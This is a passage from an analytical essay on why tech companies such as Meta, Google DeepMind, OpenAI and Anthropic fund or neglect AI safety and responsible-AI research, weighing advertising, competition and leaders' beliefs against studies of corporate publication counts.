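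Researchers' bargaining power may have mattered too. In *Human Capital's Role in Corporate Adoption of Socially Responsible Practices*, Ahmed and Jia (2024) collected the responsible AI principles of more than 8,700 companies by hand and linked them to data on job postings, academic publications and patents. They argue that companies adopt such principles to attract AI scientists, who strongly advocate responsible practices. This pressure should weaken if recruits start to care more about pay or access to chips. Meta's 2025 offers were famous for their high pay. But publishing principles costs almost nothing, so the study is only indirect evidence about why a company would pay for research.

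### Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic

Google's parent, Alphabet, provides a rough check on these explanations. It earns roughly three quarters of its revenue from advertising and has owned DeepMind since 2014. Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) counted papers on generative AI published between January 2020 and March 2025 in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*. They grouped Google's other researchers with Google DeepMind and found that the combined group published more on safety and reliability than any of the six American universities they examined. Advertising income evidently does not prevent a company from supporting a large safety programme.

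There are two reasons not to make too much of this. First, Google DeepMind's public output fell steeply between 2023 and 2024, which Strauss and colleagues connect with competition and the laboratory's new responsibility for Gemini, Google's main AI model. Second, research on model safety poses little threat to search ads, so it does not test the hostage view where that view is strongest. A better test would be whether Google lets its researchers publish on how YouTube's recommendations affect viewers. Google has been less tolerant of criticism closer to its own products. Timnit Gebru, who co-led its Ethical AI team, lost her job in December 2020 after a dispute over a paper on the risks of large language models. Google said she had resigned, and Gebru said the company had fired her.

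OpenAI treated a safety team badly at a time when ChatGPT carried no ads. In July 2023 it created the Superalignment team to find ways of controlling AI systems much more intelligent than people. It promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, to use over four years. In May 2024 the team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left, and OpenAI dissolved it. Leike wrote that his team had struggled to get computing power and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

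A defender of the patronage view could reply that this happens to research without a patron. OpenAI was losing money and needed products to attract customers and investors. The reply has some force, but former members of FAIR made a similar complaint about computing power even though Meta was profitable.

Anthropic is the strongest evidence that believing in safety is not enough to keep a company to its safety commitments. Its founders left OpenAI partly because of concerns about safety, and it earns its money by selling access to its models. In February 2026 it nevertheless dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that under the new policy Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. That condition is an unusually direct acknowledgement of competitive pressure.

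Competition led Anthropic to weaken its promise to pause, but the company did not close a research team, and it kept paying for research that its leaders considered important. By Strauss and colleagues' count, its papers on safety and reliability have far more citations than those of any university in the sample.

### What companies publish on AI's harms

Larger samples could in principle show whether advertising companies are unusual. In *The Narrow Depth and Breadth of Corporate Responsible AI Research*, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) analysed more than six million peer-reviewed articles and 32 million patent citations. They defined responsible AI research as the critical examination of AI's ethical, social and legal dimensions. Of 519 companies that had published AI research, only 34.5%, or about 179, had published any responsible AI research. Leading AI companies produced much less of it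 than conventional AI research, and on a narrower range of topics than universities did. Companies' patents also rarely cited the field, which suggests that its findings had little influence on new products.

The data end in 2022, so this neglect was already normal before the race that followed ChatGPT's release. Few of the 519 companies can have depended on advertising, so it was also normal among companies that didn't. The measure is crude because a company with one relevant paper counts the same as a company with hundreds. It also leaves out unpublished work, such as an internal audit of a hiring model.

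A newer count by Strauss and colleagues covers fewer institutions. They collected 9,439 papers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and the six universities, and used an AI model to identify 1,178 on safety and reliability. They split the credit for each paper among its authors' employers, so a paper with four authors, two of them at OpenAI, counts as half a paper for OpenAI. By this count, 16% of the companies' papers concerned safety or reliability, compared with 12% of the universities'.

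Most of the companies' safety work was on alignment and testing, usually before a model's release, while research on bias was left largely to universities. Strauss and colleagues also searched titles and abstracts for terms related to risks in actual use, such as misinformation, medical settings and persuasion. Only 4% of company papers and 6% of university papers matched. Six company papers dealt with AI's influence on behaviour, and none of them covered addiction or the relationships people form with chatbots.

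Strauss and colleagues blame both commercial incentives and a philosophy of catastrophic risk that leads researchers to study the model and neglect its users. RAI's history fits this account fairly well, since Meta broke up its central fairness team and later published a long report on biological weapons and loss of control.

The count cannot isolate the effect of advertising, though. Only two of the five companies get most of their revenue from ads. The universities had no products to protect and still did little work on harm in actual use, perhaps because they lacked data from the companies. The sample also covers only generative AI, so it excludes most research on feeds and ad delivery, where an advertising company has the strongest motive to avoid studying harm. Meta's own figures are particularly unreliable. Its total is equivalent to only 64 papers, compared with 969 for Google DeepMind,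 and is probably too low because the researchers did not collect papers from Meta's website.

Interviews can get closer to managers' reasons. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (2026) reviews 161 studies of practitioners that used interviews, surveys, workshops or observation. Such a study can show how a launch date takes priority over a fairness test, as Ali and colleagues did. But when researchers must conceal where interviewees work, readers cannot compare companies funded by advertising with others.

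### Which explanations survive

Lack of money is the easiest explanation to reject. The view that advertising holds safety work hostage remains plausible for research and enforcement that could reduce advertising revenue, but it doesn't explain the 2023 breakup of RAI or the cuts at FAIR well. Competition explains both better, and the experience of OpenAI and Anthropic supports that explanation. Leaders' beliefs probably mattered most for work on frontier risk. DeepMind and Anthropic have very different sources of income, but both had founders who took the danger seriously, and both built large programmes early. Meta did not take up the subject in earnest until its AI leadership changed.

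Advertising may also have hurt research indirectly. Advertising profits allowed Meta to join an AI race that few companies can afford. Gerut reports that Melissa Otto of S&P Global expects spending on technology infrastructure to reach $790 billion in 2026, almost double the 2025 figure. A company that has committed so much to winning has more reason to move its good researchers and chips to its next model. On this account, the way Meta spent its advertising profits hurt FAIR's staff, even though their research did not threaten those profits.

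Four companies are too few to determine how much each cause contributed, because there are more explanations than companies and many combinations fit the record equally well. For example, DeepMind's safety programme could be due to its founders' beliefs or to the distance between its London laboratory and Google's advertising business. The companies also hire each other's staff and react to each other's launches, so they are not really four independent cases. Within Meta, too much changed at once to separate the causes. In the ten months from June 2025, Wang arrived, LeCun left, California's law took effect and Meta tried to recover from Llama 4.

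OpenAI may soon provide a cleaner comparison, because it began testing ads in ChatGPT in early 2026 while its chief executive and most of its competitors stayed the same. If OpenAI publishes less about ChatGPT's effects on its users as its advertising income grows, while Anthropic's research on Claude's users continues, that would be much better evidence for the hostage view than Meta's history is.
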